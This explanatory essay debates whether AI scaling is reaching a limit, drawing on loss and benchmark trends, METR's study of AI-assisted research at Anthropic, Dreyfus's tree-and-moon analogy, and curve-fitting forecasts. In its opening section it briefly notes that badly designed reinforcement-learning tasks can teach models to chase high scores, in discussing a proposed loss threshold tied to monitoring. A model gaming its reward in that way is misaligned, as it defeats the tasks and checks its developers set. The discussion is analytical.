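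Kaplan published these figures in reply to a proposal by Pachocki, who wants AI companies to agree not to go below certain losses until they can monitor the resulting models well enough. According to IT之家, Kaplan objects that the loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Developers could also game the measure, and a limit on pretraining alone might push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed tasks can teach a model to aim for high scores.

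The first objection also applies to using the loss to judge whether AI has reached a limit. Ability grew quickly while OpenAI's loss was flat, and it hasn't grown seven times faster since the loss began to drop. On Epoch AI's index, the score of OpenAI's best model rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 155.1 in December and 161.7 in April 2026. That is about 1.2 points a month before the break in the loss and 1.5 points a month around it. Most of the scores are uncertain by about three points either way.

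METR suggested a reason for this mismatch on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while long reasoning helps on most capability tests, so a model can improve on one measure without improving equally on the other. METR presents this as a hypothesis and has reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual research.

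### What caused the acceleration?

OpenAI mostly credits long-term research and investment in compute. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw gives a similar but more detailed explanation, in which OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied the methods it had accumulated, and then scaled up quickly with compute it already had. If this is right, the sudden drop was partly a catch-up, and the rate of 0.156 a year won't last.

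METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying test scores for unreleased models, training compute and staff surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that scores on the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The staff are confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. They tentatively attribute about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI assistance with research, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

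Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the figure of 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR adds that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the contrast, and that the index focuses on tasks with checkable answers.

Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence for AI's share, because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

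The remaining evidence includes employees' estimates of their own productivity. Users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Such estimates are unreliable. In an early 2025 experiment, METR found that AI made experienced programmers 19% slower. A later experiment suggested that AI had begun to save time, about 18% for programmers from the first study and 4% for new recruits, but neither result excluded a slowdown. Programmers who expected large benefits may also have avoided this experiment because it required them to do some tasks without AI.

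Karthik Tadepalli disputes AI's share by distinguishing the compute for training a finished model from the compute for research experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of progress in AI software:

> progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour, progress speeds up by a factor of only 1.46. The speed of progress doubles if the company also doubles its research compute, which it has good reason to do because researchers with more ideas need more experiments. Tadepalli counts that compute separately and attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. METR's finding about training compute can still be correct, because a company can run many more experiments without growing its final training runs any faster.

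A pseudonymous researcher offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If so, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at roughly twice the old rate. If AI assistance is the main cause, the rate should keep increasing as the assistants improve. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single speedup, but that its unreleased models already favour AI assistance as the main cause. A few more months of scores would be much better evidence.

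All of these explanations count against the claim that AI progress has generally stalled. Loss and test scores have both improved at two leading companies, and METR found no bottleneck likely to stop Anthropic in the next 12 months, though it isn't confident about that. But in none of these explanations is scale the only cause of progress. McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

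Steady growth in training compute may still account for part of the current pace, because METR's finding concerns only the increase in pace. If that growth accounted for half of the old pace and continued unchanged, it would account for about a quarter of the new one.

### Does real work lag behind the tests?

Most of this evidence comes from tests with clear answers, which Naam argues are badly misleading about real work. OpenAI and Google have published how often AI succeeds at tasks of different lengths inside their own companies. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, AI handles tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on capability scores and METR's time horizon are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google, or roughly nine and six hours.

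Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Another part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If the companies' figures reflect expert speed, the gap could shrink to a factor of three or four. Naam thinks the gap is too large for this difference alone to explain.

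Software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in a popular benchmark, according to a separate study in METR's *Notes* (2026). A change can pass every test and still be badly written or break something that nobody tested. The result fits the 2025 prediction by sceptics such as Marcus and Ruthenis that reinforcement learning would work best where a computer can check the result.

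For the question of limits, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if task lengths doubled every four months, real work would trail the tests by around 20 months. But Naam finds that task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the tests will increasingly overstate what AI can do at work. However, four months at one company is a short record, and METR has seen signs that Anthropic's index sometimes understates the growth of real-world effects.

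## What does the tree-and-moon analogy show?

The analogy compares AI research to climbing a tree to reach the moon. Every metre climbed brings the climber closer, but no tree is tall enough, so faster progress would not impress someone who accepts the analogy. This is the best-known argument by analogy for a limit in kind. It predates ChatGPT by more than half a century and was about a very different kind of AI.

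### Who said it, and when

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made this analogy in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the American research institute RAND. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited a collection of AI papers, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim "tangible progress toward flight ...".

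Dreyfus then asked what kind of difficulty AI had run into. Researchers might face diminishing returns, like someone accelerating towards the speed of light who needs more and more energy for each gain. Or they might face a discontinuity, a limit in kind, like the man in the tree. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus repeated the comparison and added that a discontinuity calls for "entirely different techniques" rather than greater effort.

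In 2012 Dreyfus credited the related phrase "first step fallacy" to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In 1960 Bar-Hillel wrote that early success in machine translation had created an illusion that a working system was close, because the problems solved so far were the simplest ones. In a later talk, which Dreyfus quotes in the 1972 book, Bar-Hillel said that getting a computer to do something a little is a much smaller step than getting it to do it well. The quoted passage doesn't contain the phrase, but Dreyfus uses it elsewhere in the book, about Marvin Minsky of MIT.

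The monkey that often appears in the story seems to be a later addition. White (2019), in *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"*, quotes the monkey version from an article Dreyfus published in 2007. By 2012 Dreyfus was also using a version with a hill and the sky.

Bar-Hillel thought AI researchers were heading in the right direction but were underestimating how hard the remaining work would be. Dreyfus thought this was too generous, because their work might not be leading towards intelligence at all.

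### What Dreyfus was criticising

Dreyfus was writing about programs that followed rules written by hand. One of them, the Logic Theorist, used rules of thumb to search for proofs and proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work on logic. A chess program by the same group lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. American government agencies had spent about $16 million over ten years on machine translation without getting a useful system.

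Dreyfus also tried to explain these failures. A good chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece, while a program has to check possible moves one by one, and their number grows exponentially as it looks further ahead. A programmer could try to save time with a rule for when a piece is in danger. But danger depends on the whole position, including threats to other pieces, so the rule will either omit something important or define danger in terms of itself.

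Dreyfus insisted that critics of AI explain what would stop its progress. In a 1974 letter to The New York Review of Books, he criticised a report by the mathematician James Lighthill, who had recommended that Britain stop funding AI. Dreyfus objected that Lighthill argued mostly from past disappointments. If the only obstacle Lighthill could name was exponential growth in the number of possibilities a program must search, Dreyfus argued, better heuristics might soon overcome it.

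Most of Dreyfus's explanation doesn't apply to scaled neural networks. Nobody writes a definition of danger for a network that learns chess from examples. In his 1965 paper, Dreyfus quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that works with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", which describes a neural network fairly well. Dreyfus said such abilities would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, but he was wrong, since neural networks run on digital chips. In his 1972 book, however, he accepted that a digital computer could simulate a neural network, and said this would not vindicate the heuristic programs he was attacking. In a later essay, he and his brother Stuart treated modelling the brain as the main alternative to manipulating symbols.

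On Dreyfus's own account, neural networks could be one of the "entirely different techniques" rather than a taller tree. Anyone who uses the analogy to argue against scaling therefore needs new reasons to think it applies. The 1972 book argues that computers are limited because they lack a body, which might still apply, but that argument is about learning from the physical world, and the tree analogy doesn't strengthen it.

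### Huts, ladders and jet fuel

Eric Holloway's *We Can't Build a Hut to the Moon* (Mind Matters, March 2023) adapts the story to ChatGPT. A tribe notices that standing on a hut brings people closer to the moon, so it builds a gigantic hut, runs out of mud and rocks, and still can't reach the moon. Holloway thinks AI is in the same position because of combinatorial explosion. Each extra character multiplies the number of possible texts by at least 26, so he argues that ChatGPT's coherence should fall exponentially as its answers get longer.

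Dreyfus had found this kind of argument inadequate in Lighthill's work. There are at least 26¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 characters, but neither a person nor a model searches through them all. A model picks one token at a time, so a text ten times as long takes about ten times as many choices. Holloway's prediction resembles Yann LeCun's claim about compounding errors, and the long proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against both.

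The sceptic in Patel's invented debate says that no amount of jet fuel will get an aeroplane to the moon. This is a better comparison than the hut because it points to a missing ingredient. A jet engine burns its fuel with oxygen from the air, and the wings need air to produce lift, so extra fuel can't help where there is no air. The sceptic suggests that AI's missing ingredient is the ability to generalise. Patel himself was not convinced. He gave a 70% probability that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040.

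*The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replaces the tree with Mount Everest. A commenter pointed out that the summit would be a great place to launch a rocket if you could get one up there, because the air is thinner and gravity is slightly weaker. Similarly, a method that can't reach the goal may still help people find one that can, and AI models already do some of the research on their successors. If scaled models helped invent what comes after them, a limit in kind would matter much less.

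### How an argument from analogy works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the basic form as follows:

In an argument by analogy, we start with two things, S and T, that are similar in certain known respects. S has a further feature Q, so we infer that T also has Q or a similar feature.

S is the familiar case, called the source, and T is the disputed case, called the target. The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true, so the strength of the argument depends on which similarities one has found.

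The philosopher Mary Hesse suggested in 1966 writing the features of an analogy's source and target in two columns. Horizontal relations are the similarities and differences between the columns. Vertical relations hold within a column, as when one feature of the source causes another. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Hesse thought that in fruitful scientific analogies, causal relations connect the features within each column.

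Two eighteenth-century arguments show why the vertical relations matter. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited because they resemble the Earth. They orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. The similarities are real, but Reid gave no reason to think that they produce life. Joseph Priestley had argued more successfully in 1769 that the force between electric charges falls off as the square of the distance. His evidence was that there is no electrical influence inside a hollow charged sphere, just as there is no gravitational force inside a hollow shell of uniform density. For gravity, this follows mathematically from the inverse-square law, so Priestley had a good reason to expect a similar law for electricity.

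The philosopher Paul Bartha builds his theory on this difference. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* explains his objection that the usual guidelines rely too heavily on horizontal relations and on vague ideas of what makes an analogy good. Bartha asks for a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the conclusion, and a reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target. Bartha (2020) agrees with fellow philosopher John Norton that analogical reasoning has no universal formal logic, so we have to look at the facts of each case.

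### The analogy line by line

The tallest known tree, a redwood in California, is about 116 metres high. The moon is on average 384,400 kilometres away, so climbing the tree covers about one three-millionth of the distance. Biologists put the maximum height of a tree at around 130 metres, partly because raising water to the top leaves gets harder as a tree grows. The table gives the AI counterpart of each fact.

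| | Tree and moon | Scaling and AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Climbing | Adding data and compute |
| Measure of progress | Height in metres | Loss, test scores or length of tasks |
| Distance to the goal | 384,400 km | Unknown |
| Highest point the method can reach | About 130 metres | Unknown |
| Reason it stops there | Mainly the difficulty of raising water | Several candidates, all disputed |
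| Method that would work | A rocket | Unknown, though brains show that general intelligence is possible |

Climbing corresponds well enough to scaling, and gaining height to a falling loss. But projects that succeed also start with this kind of progress. Someone climbing a 20-metre tree to reach a nest at the top begins with the same first metre as someone trying to reach the moon. We therefore can't tell from early progress which climb AI resembles.

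We know that climbing a tree will not get us to the moon because we know how tall trees grow and how far away the moon is, both in metres. For AI, we lack both numbers and often a common unit. Nobody knows at what loss a model would become an AGI, or whether loss alone determines it. Task length would be a better unit. If the goal were to do a year of a person's work unaided, or roughly 2,000 working hours, researchers could compare that with the longest tasks that models complete today. They would still need to know the longest tasks that scaling could ever reach, which corresponds to the maximum height of a tree.

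The tree-and-moon analogy expresses the belief that scaling will fail but gives no evidence for it. To support that belief, one would need a mechanism that stops scaling, as the difficulty of raising water stops trees from growing taller. Irreducible loss, compounding errors, and the theorems about transformers are candidates, but none has yet established a ceiling below human ability. If one did, it would be enough by itself, and the analogy would only illustrate it.

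In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares deep learning to the engines that made aeroplanes possible, and human-level intelligence to the moon, which only something like a rocket could reach. He admits that his belief came before the analogy. He also says that nobody knows how deep "our gravity well" is. If the Earth had four times its diameter at the same density, gravity at its surface would be four times as strong, and chemical rockets might never be enough. Brooks says that two hundred years ago nobody could have given a convincing argument either way about chemical rockets.

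That seems right, but it undermines Brooks's confidence that today's AI can't reach human-level intelligence. We know that aeroplanes can't reach the moon because we know what lies in between. If we don't know what stands between current AI and human-level intelligence, we can't yet tell which methods could get us there.

A reader of the essay objected that the space between the Earth and the moon is empty, whereas there are many useful systems between today's AI and a human mind. The reader suggested comparing AI to organic chemistry instead. People once thought that only a vital force could produce the molecules of living things, but chemists gradually learned to make more and more complex ones. This analogy fits the known facts about AI about as well as the moon analogy does but suggests the opposite conclusion, so the conclusion depends mostly on which analogy is chosen.

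Dreyfus's comparison still refutes the common inference that if every step brings us closer to a goal, enough steps will get us there. A single counterexample is enough to refute a general rule, and it doesn't have to resemble AI in any other way. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, retells the story of how some people in the 1960s made this mistake when years of ever faster airliners led them to expect commercial space travel soon. An optimist who extends a line on a chart to AGI therefore needs a further reason to think the trend will continue that far.

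### Aeroplanes that don't flap

Optimists make their own comparison with flight, arguing that because aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, a machine might think without working like a brain. The aeroplane example also refutes the general rule that a machine can do what nature does only by copying nature's method. It is a good answer to anyone who says language models can't be intelligent simply because they differ from brains.

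The comparison with flight doesn't show whether language models are more like the Wright brothers' aeroplane or the many machines that never left the ground. There is also less agreement about the goal. Everyone can see whether a machine is flying, but people who agree about everything a model can do may still disagree about whether it understands.

### Larger primate brains

Patel's believer cites the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's finding that a human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its mass. Rodent brains gain fewer neurons for the same increase in size. The believer infers that evolution found an unusually scalable design in primates, much as AI researchers did with the transformer, and that three times the scale "plus some finetuning" could remove any fundamental limit chimpanzees had.

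The human brain is a closer comparison than trees or aeroplanes, since general intelligence did follow from a larger version of an existing design. It is less certain how much of that intelligence came from the increase in size. Human ancestors also acquired language and culture, and their brains had millions of years to change in other ways. These changes seem too large to describe as fine-tuning. The number of neurons can't be the whole explanation, because an African elephant has about three times as many as a person, though most are in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement.

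The comparison also depends on transformers scaling like primate brains. A sceptic can accept all of Herculano-Houzel's findings and argue that transformers scale more like rodent brains. Still, the human brain shows that a larger version of a design can sometimes do things that smaller versions can't, so a chimpanzee's failure at algebra would have been poor evidence of a limit on all primate brains.

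### Chess programs that search

Chess matters more than the other examples because Dreyfus used it as evidence. In the late 1960s MacHack, a program from MIT, once spent 15 minutes on a move and considered 26,000 alternatives, while a person considers 100 or 200. Dreyfus concluded that people were doing something other than counting through moves. By 1972 he thought MacHack had reached a "point of saturation", as one should expect of a digital computer. MIT's Seymour Papert wrote a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, in which a section called "Computers Can't Play Chess" is followed by one called "Nor Can Dreyfus", and MacHack did beat Dreyfus at chess.

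In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching. It examined about 200 million positions a second, roughly seven million times as many as MacHack. Good search methods can ignore most moves, so looking one move further ahead (by either player) multiplies the work by about six. A computer seven million times as fast can therefore look about nine moves further. Dreyfus was right that the difficulty grows exponentially, and probably right that people play in some other way. But beating the best human player took only a limited depth of search, and computers became fast enough to reach it, so scaling up search was enough in chess.

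Richard Sutton cited this episode in *The Bitter Lesson* because researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of chess lost out to those who relied on search. The contrast is less clear than that suggests, since Deep Blue also contained a good deal of hand-written chess knowledge. Dreyfus had noticed a similar pattern in 1965. A simple program without heuristics had proved all 52 of the Logic Theorist's theorems in under five minutes, and wherever anyone had compared programs with and without heuristics, those without did at least as well.

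More computing power helped in chess because a computer can play out any sequence of moves perfectly and tell who has won. The comparison with chess applies quite well to mathematics and programming, where a computer can also check the results, but much less to running a hospital or settling a legal dispute. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* points out that GPT-4 was not a product of scale alone, since developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers.

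### Langley's aircraft

Samuel Langley, who headed the Smithsonian Institution, is often cited as a warning about AI. *Aerodromes and LLMs* (2026) says that he flew an unmanned steam-powered aircraft weighing 11 kilograms on 6 May 1896. *Are LLMs a Langley steam plane?* (2025) points out that his unmanned machines flew three to five times as far as the Wright brothers did years later. But in 1903 his full-sized aircraft fell into the Potomac River.

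In a September 2026 column in News India Times, Gautam Mukunda says that Langley failed because his model aircraft "didn't scale". Langley had $50,000 from the government and an engine four times as powerful as the Wrights'. The Wrights tested up to 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and, as bicycle mechanics, knew that a pilot could keep an unstable machine upright by constantly correcting it.

As an argument against scaling AI, the comparison with Langley relies on two meanings of "scale". Langley had to make his aircraft physically bigger. If every dimension doubles, an aircraft's weight goes up eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice the weight. Scaling laws show no similar penalty for language models over the range researchers have measured.

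Mukunda's point about correction is more useful. He expects AI to advance more slowly where feedback is slow, as in cancer research. That claim doesn't depend on what happened to Langley, but a shortage of feedback is a supply limit.

*Aerodromes and LLMs* uses Langley to examine a question about investment, namely what happens when people put all their resources into the front-runner. Even if language models had no fundamental limit, spending nearly everything on them could be a mistake, because another approach might reach the same abilities sooner or at lower cost. Langley's steam engines did fly, for example, but aviation went on to use other kinds of engine.

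### What an analogy can do

An analogy can be useful without proving anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between making an idea probable and making it plausible enough to investigate. Charles Darwin wrote in 1860 that the comparison with selective breeding, together with other evidence, made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree". He then tested the idea by seeing how many facts it could explain.

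The moon comparison can suggest research in the same way. If scaling is like climbing a tree, some ability should level off well below the human level as compute grows, and there should be a reason for it. Gary Marcus was looking for something like this when he cited a test of implied meaning on which larger models barely improved. One year's scores weren't enough, but a curve that stayed flat over several large increases in compute would be real evidence, especially with an explanation.

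An analogy can also mislead researchers. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound, so they searched the colours of that light for the patterns of musical harmonics. Quantum theory later provided a different explanation. Researchers who think of AI as a tree, or as a growing brain, could similarly spend years looking for what their analogy leads them to expect.

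Dreyfus used analogy mainly to shift the burden of proof. Feigenbaum and Feldman had asked whether there was any reason to think AI would never reach human intelligence, and answered "None whatever", because nobody had shown that there was an insurmountable hurdle. Dreyfus rewrote their passage as the speech of a fifteenth-century alchemist trying to turn lead into gold. The alchemist could also have truthfully said that nobody had proved this impossible.

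Alchemy is a better comparison for sceptics than the tree. Chemical reactions can't turn lead into gold because they don't change an atom's nucleus, which determines what element it is. No amount of further chemistry could have overcome this limit, and it existed for centuries before anyone could explain it. So the lack of an agreed mechanism today doesn't show that scaling has no such limit. In 1965, when optimists had little more than a few promising programs, it was fair to ask them for evidence that their methods could succeed.

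The alchemists never made any gold, and Dreyfus thought AI should be judged by comparing its promises with its results. His example was Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Computers have since done both, though the chess victory came 30 years late and the major proofs of 2026 came almost 60 years late. The proofs needed neural networks, which were not the programs Simon had in mind, so Dreyfus could still say that researchers had to change their method. Sceptics who now use the analogy against neural networks can't say that these have produced no results. They have to name an ability that is still missing and explain why more data and compute won't provide it.

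## Can growth curves show when progress will level off?

One popular argument is that AI's abilities will level off because they have been growing exponentially, and nothing can grow exponentially forever. On this view, every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off.

Growth that depends on finite resources eventually levels off, but we can't infer from this when progress will plateau or at what level. The plateau could be far above human ability.

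### Where sigmoids come from

The standard example is an epidemic, in which cases grow exponentially while nearly everyone a patient meets can still catch the disease, then more slowly as fewer such people remain. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, gives the example of a growing child. Babies roughly triple their weight in their first year, and one that kept tripling it every year would weigh about 200 tonnes at the age of ten. We know this won't happen because we have seen other children grow up, and no one could work out an adult's weight from the first year's figures alone.

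Technologies level off too. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses the aircraft speed record in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). Three or four generations of engine each improved until they neared their limits and a better type replaced them. The present record, about 3,500 km/h, dates from 1976. Alexander blames both the limits of the last engine type and a lack of will to pay for a better one. The second reason seems more important, because the rocket-powered X-15 had already flown twice as fast in 1967. (It doesn't hold the record because a bomber carried it into the air.)

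Processor clock speeds doubled about every two years between 1993, when Intel's Pentium ran at 60 MHz, and 2004, when its Pentium 4 ran at 3,800 MHz. Twenty more years at that rate would have given several million MHz, but the fastest desktop chips of 2024 ran at about 6,000 MHz because higher speeds produce more heat than manufacturers can remove. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling after 2004. That trend, Moore's law, lasted for more than 50 years, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. Both trends looked like steady exponentials in 2004, so engineers could not tell from the curves alone which would level off first, though those who understood the heat problem had a reason to expect it would be clock speeds.

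### Why early data cannot locate the bend

The simplest sigmoid is the logistic curve:

> x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate, and t₀ is the inflection point, where the curve has reached half its ceiling and stops getting steeper. The same curve follows from a rule about growth:

> growth per year = r × x × (1 − x/K)

The last factor, the damping, is the only part of the rule that contains the ceiling, K. When x is 1% of K, the damping slows growth by 1%, and the curve lies exactly 1% below a pure exponential. Estimating K from such data requires detecting that 1% difference.

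The table shows two logistic curves that both start at 1 and initially double every year. Their ceilings are 1,000 and 10,000.

| Year | Pure exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.99 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 64 | 60.2 | 63.6 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 250 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 2,906 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 985 | 8,676 |

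The curves differ by 1.3% after four years and by about 5% after six. Measurements of AI are far too imprecise to show differences this small. METR's time horizon for a model is the task length at which it has an even chance of success. For Claude Opus 4.6, this was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Data points this uncertain would fit all three columns up to year 8.

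More careful measurement does little to show where progress will level off. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Researchers therefore know the growth rate r fairly well, but r contains no information about the ceiling K.

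Several other sources reach the same conclusion. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) finds that sigmoids fitted to time series usually forecast poorly unless the data cover both sides of the inflection point. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) concludes that nobody can calculate an epidemic's turning point with certainty before it arrives. One reason METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives for not fitting a logistic curve is that tiny changes in the early data can produce very different ceilings.

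METR also says it has seen no sign of growth slowing, but by the same mathematics, this is weak evidence against a nearby ceiling. A ceiling ten times higher delays the slowdown by only 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months if time horizons double every four months.

The LessWrong reanalysis *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four kinds of curve to METR's results up to GPT-5.2. All four matched the data about equally well, but their forecasts differed. On a steady exponential, models would have an even chance of completing month-long tasks by September 2028, and on an accelerating curve by November 2027. The S-shaped curve almost never reached that level.

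### The choice of units

Whether a trend looks like an exponential or a sigmoid also depends on the measure. Scores on tests such as MMLU have a ceiling, and METR chose to measure progress by task length partly because it has no ceiling.

Another problem with task length is that difficulty for AI doesn't rise steadily with it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task was for AI, then compared this with the time it took people. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A burst of progress on the chart could partly reflect models moving through this easier range. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth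 in measured horizons, but they show that equal steps on the chart needn't be equal gains in ability.

### Plateaus forecast too early

Alexander's essay gives examples of forecasters predicting too early that a trend would level off. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates in certain countries would level off, but they kept falling at the same pace. The forecasters knew that birth rates can't drop below zero, but still misjudged when the decline would slow. The World Energy Outlook also predicted year after year that new solar installations would level off, but they kept growing.

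Alexander picked these cases because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. One could also list trends that people extended too far, such as processor clock speeds. His cases do show that a trend can outlast many predictions of its end, even if it must eventually level off.

### The Wharton forecast

Alexander's main example is a Wharton School paper, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), which fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for the 15 leading models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. METR had placed the inflection point of such a curve far in the future. Ge and colleagues placed it on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

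Part of the difference comes from how each group measures error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, so a 10% error on a three-hour horizon counts 20 times as much as a 100% error on GPT-4's four-minute horizon. As a result, the early models, which show the exponential growth most clearly, hardly affect the fit. The logistic curve had about a twelfth of the average squared error of METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the two curves were fitted to minimise different errors.

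A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which was released two months after the supposed inflection point. That implies a ceiling of no more than roughly four and a half hours. The paper is dated 9 February 2026. On 20 February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval of 5 to 66 hours is entirely above that ceiling.

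The simple curve therefore failed almost immediately, but Ge and colleagues had said that it was not a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were. Their later conference version repeats the disclaimer, despite its firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which Claude Opus 4.6's performance doesn't refute. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for reasoning, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. Its projections stay close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flatten. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains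 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that growth on some kinds of task was still exponential. That counts against the second model too, but Ge and colleagues predicted a plateau only if no breakthrough as large as reasoning came along, and someone could argue that the pretraining advances of 2026 were such a breakthrough.

### Lindy's law

Alexander proposes Lindy's law as a default guess for when progress will level off, if curve fitting can't predict it. Under this rule, we should expect a trend of unknown cause to last about as long again as it already has.

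The reasoning starts by assuming that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. There is a 50% chance that we are in the second half, in which case the time remaining is shorter than the time elapsed. There is a 25% chance that we are in the last quarter, in which case less than a third of the elapsed time remains. In general, for a trend that has lasted t years:

> P(it ends within s more years) = s / (t + s)

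Alexander dates the scaling era from 2019, so it was seven years old when he wrote. That gives a median forecast of seven more years and a 2/9 (22%) chance that the era ends within two years.

However, "about as long again" is ambiguous. In Alexander's version, the median remaining life equals the age, and the mean is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signals from alien technology might persist, defines the law by the mean. If the mean remaining life equals the age t, the chance of lasting s more years is (t/(t + s))², which changes the forecasts considerably.

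| Version of the law | 25% chance of ending within | 50% chance of ending within | Chance that a seven-year trend ends within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median remaining life equals age | 0.33 × age | 1 × age | 22% |
| Mean remaining life equals age | 0.15 × age | 0.41 × age | 40% |

### Waiting for a successor to language models

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander uses the rule to dispute the common belief that AGI must be far away if, as critics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus think, it needs a new method. He reasons that nine years have passed since the transformer appeared in 2017, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine more years, with a 25% chance of less than three. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median is 16 years and the 25% point is just over five.

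He expects the new method to spread quickly. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the computers needed for that now exist. He also thinks the growing number of researchers will make up for the remaining discoveries being harder.

The argument works against anyone who concludes that AGI is decades away just because we need a new method, but it is much weaker as a forecast. Alexander's list of landmarks has a gap of 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. Someone using the rule in 1976 would have given a median wait of nine years, and the actual wait was 34. The formula gave a wait that long a 21% chance, so this doesn't refute the rule, but it shows that the rule allows for a wide range of waits. An advance as important as the transformer also might not be the one that AGI needs,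 and AGI might need several.

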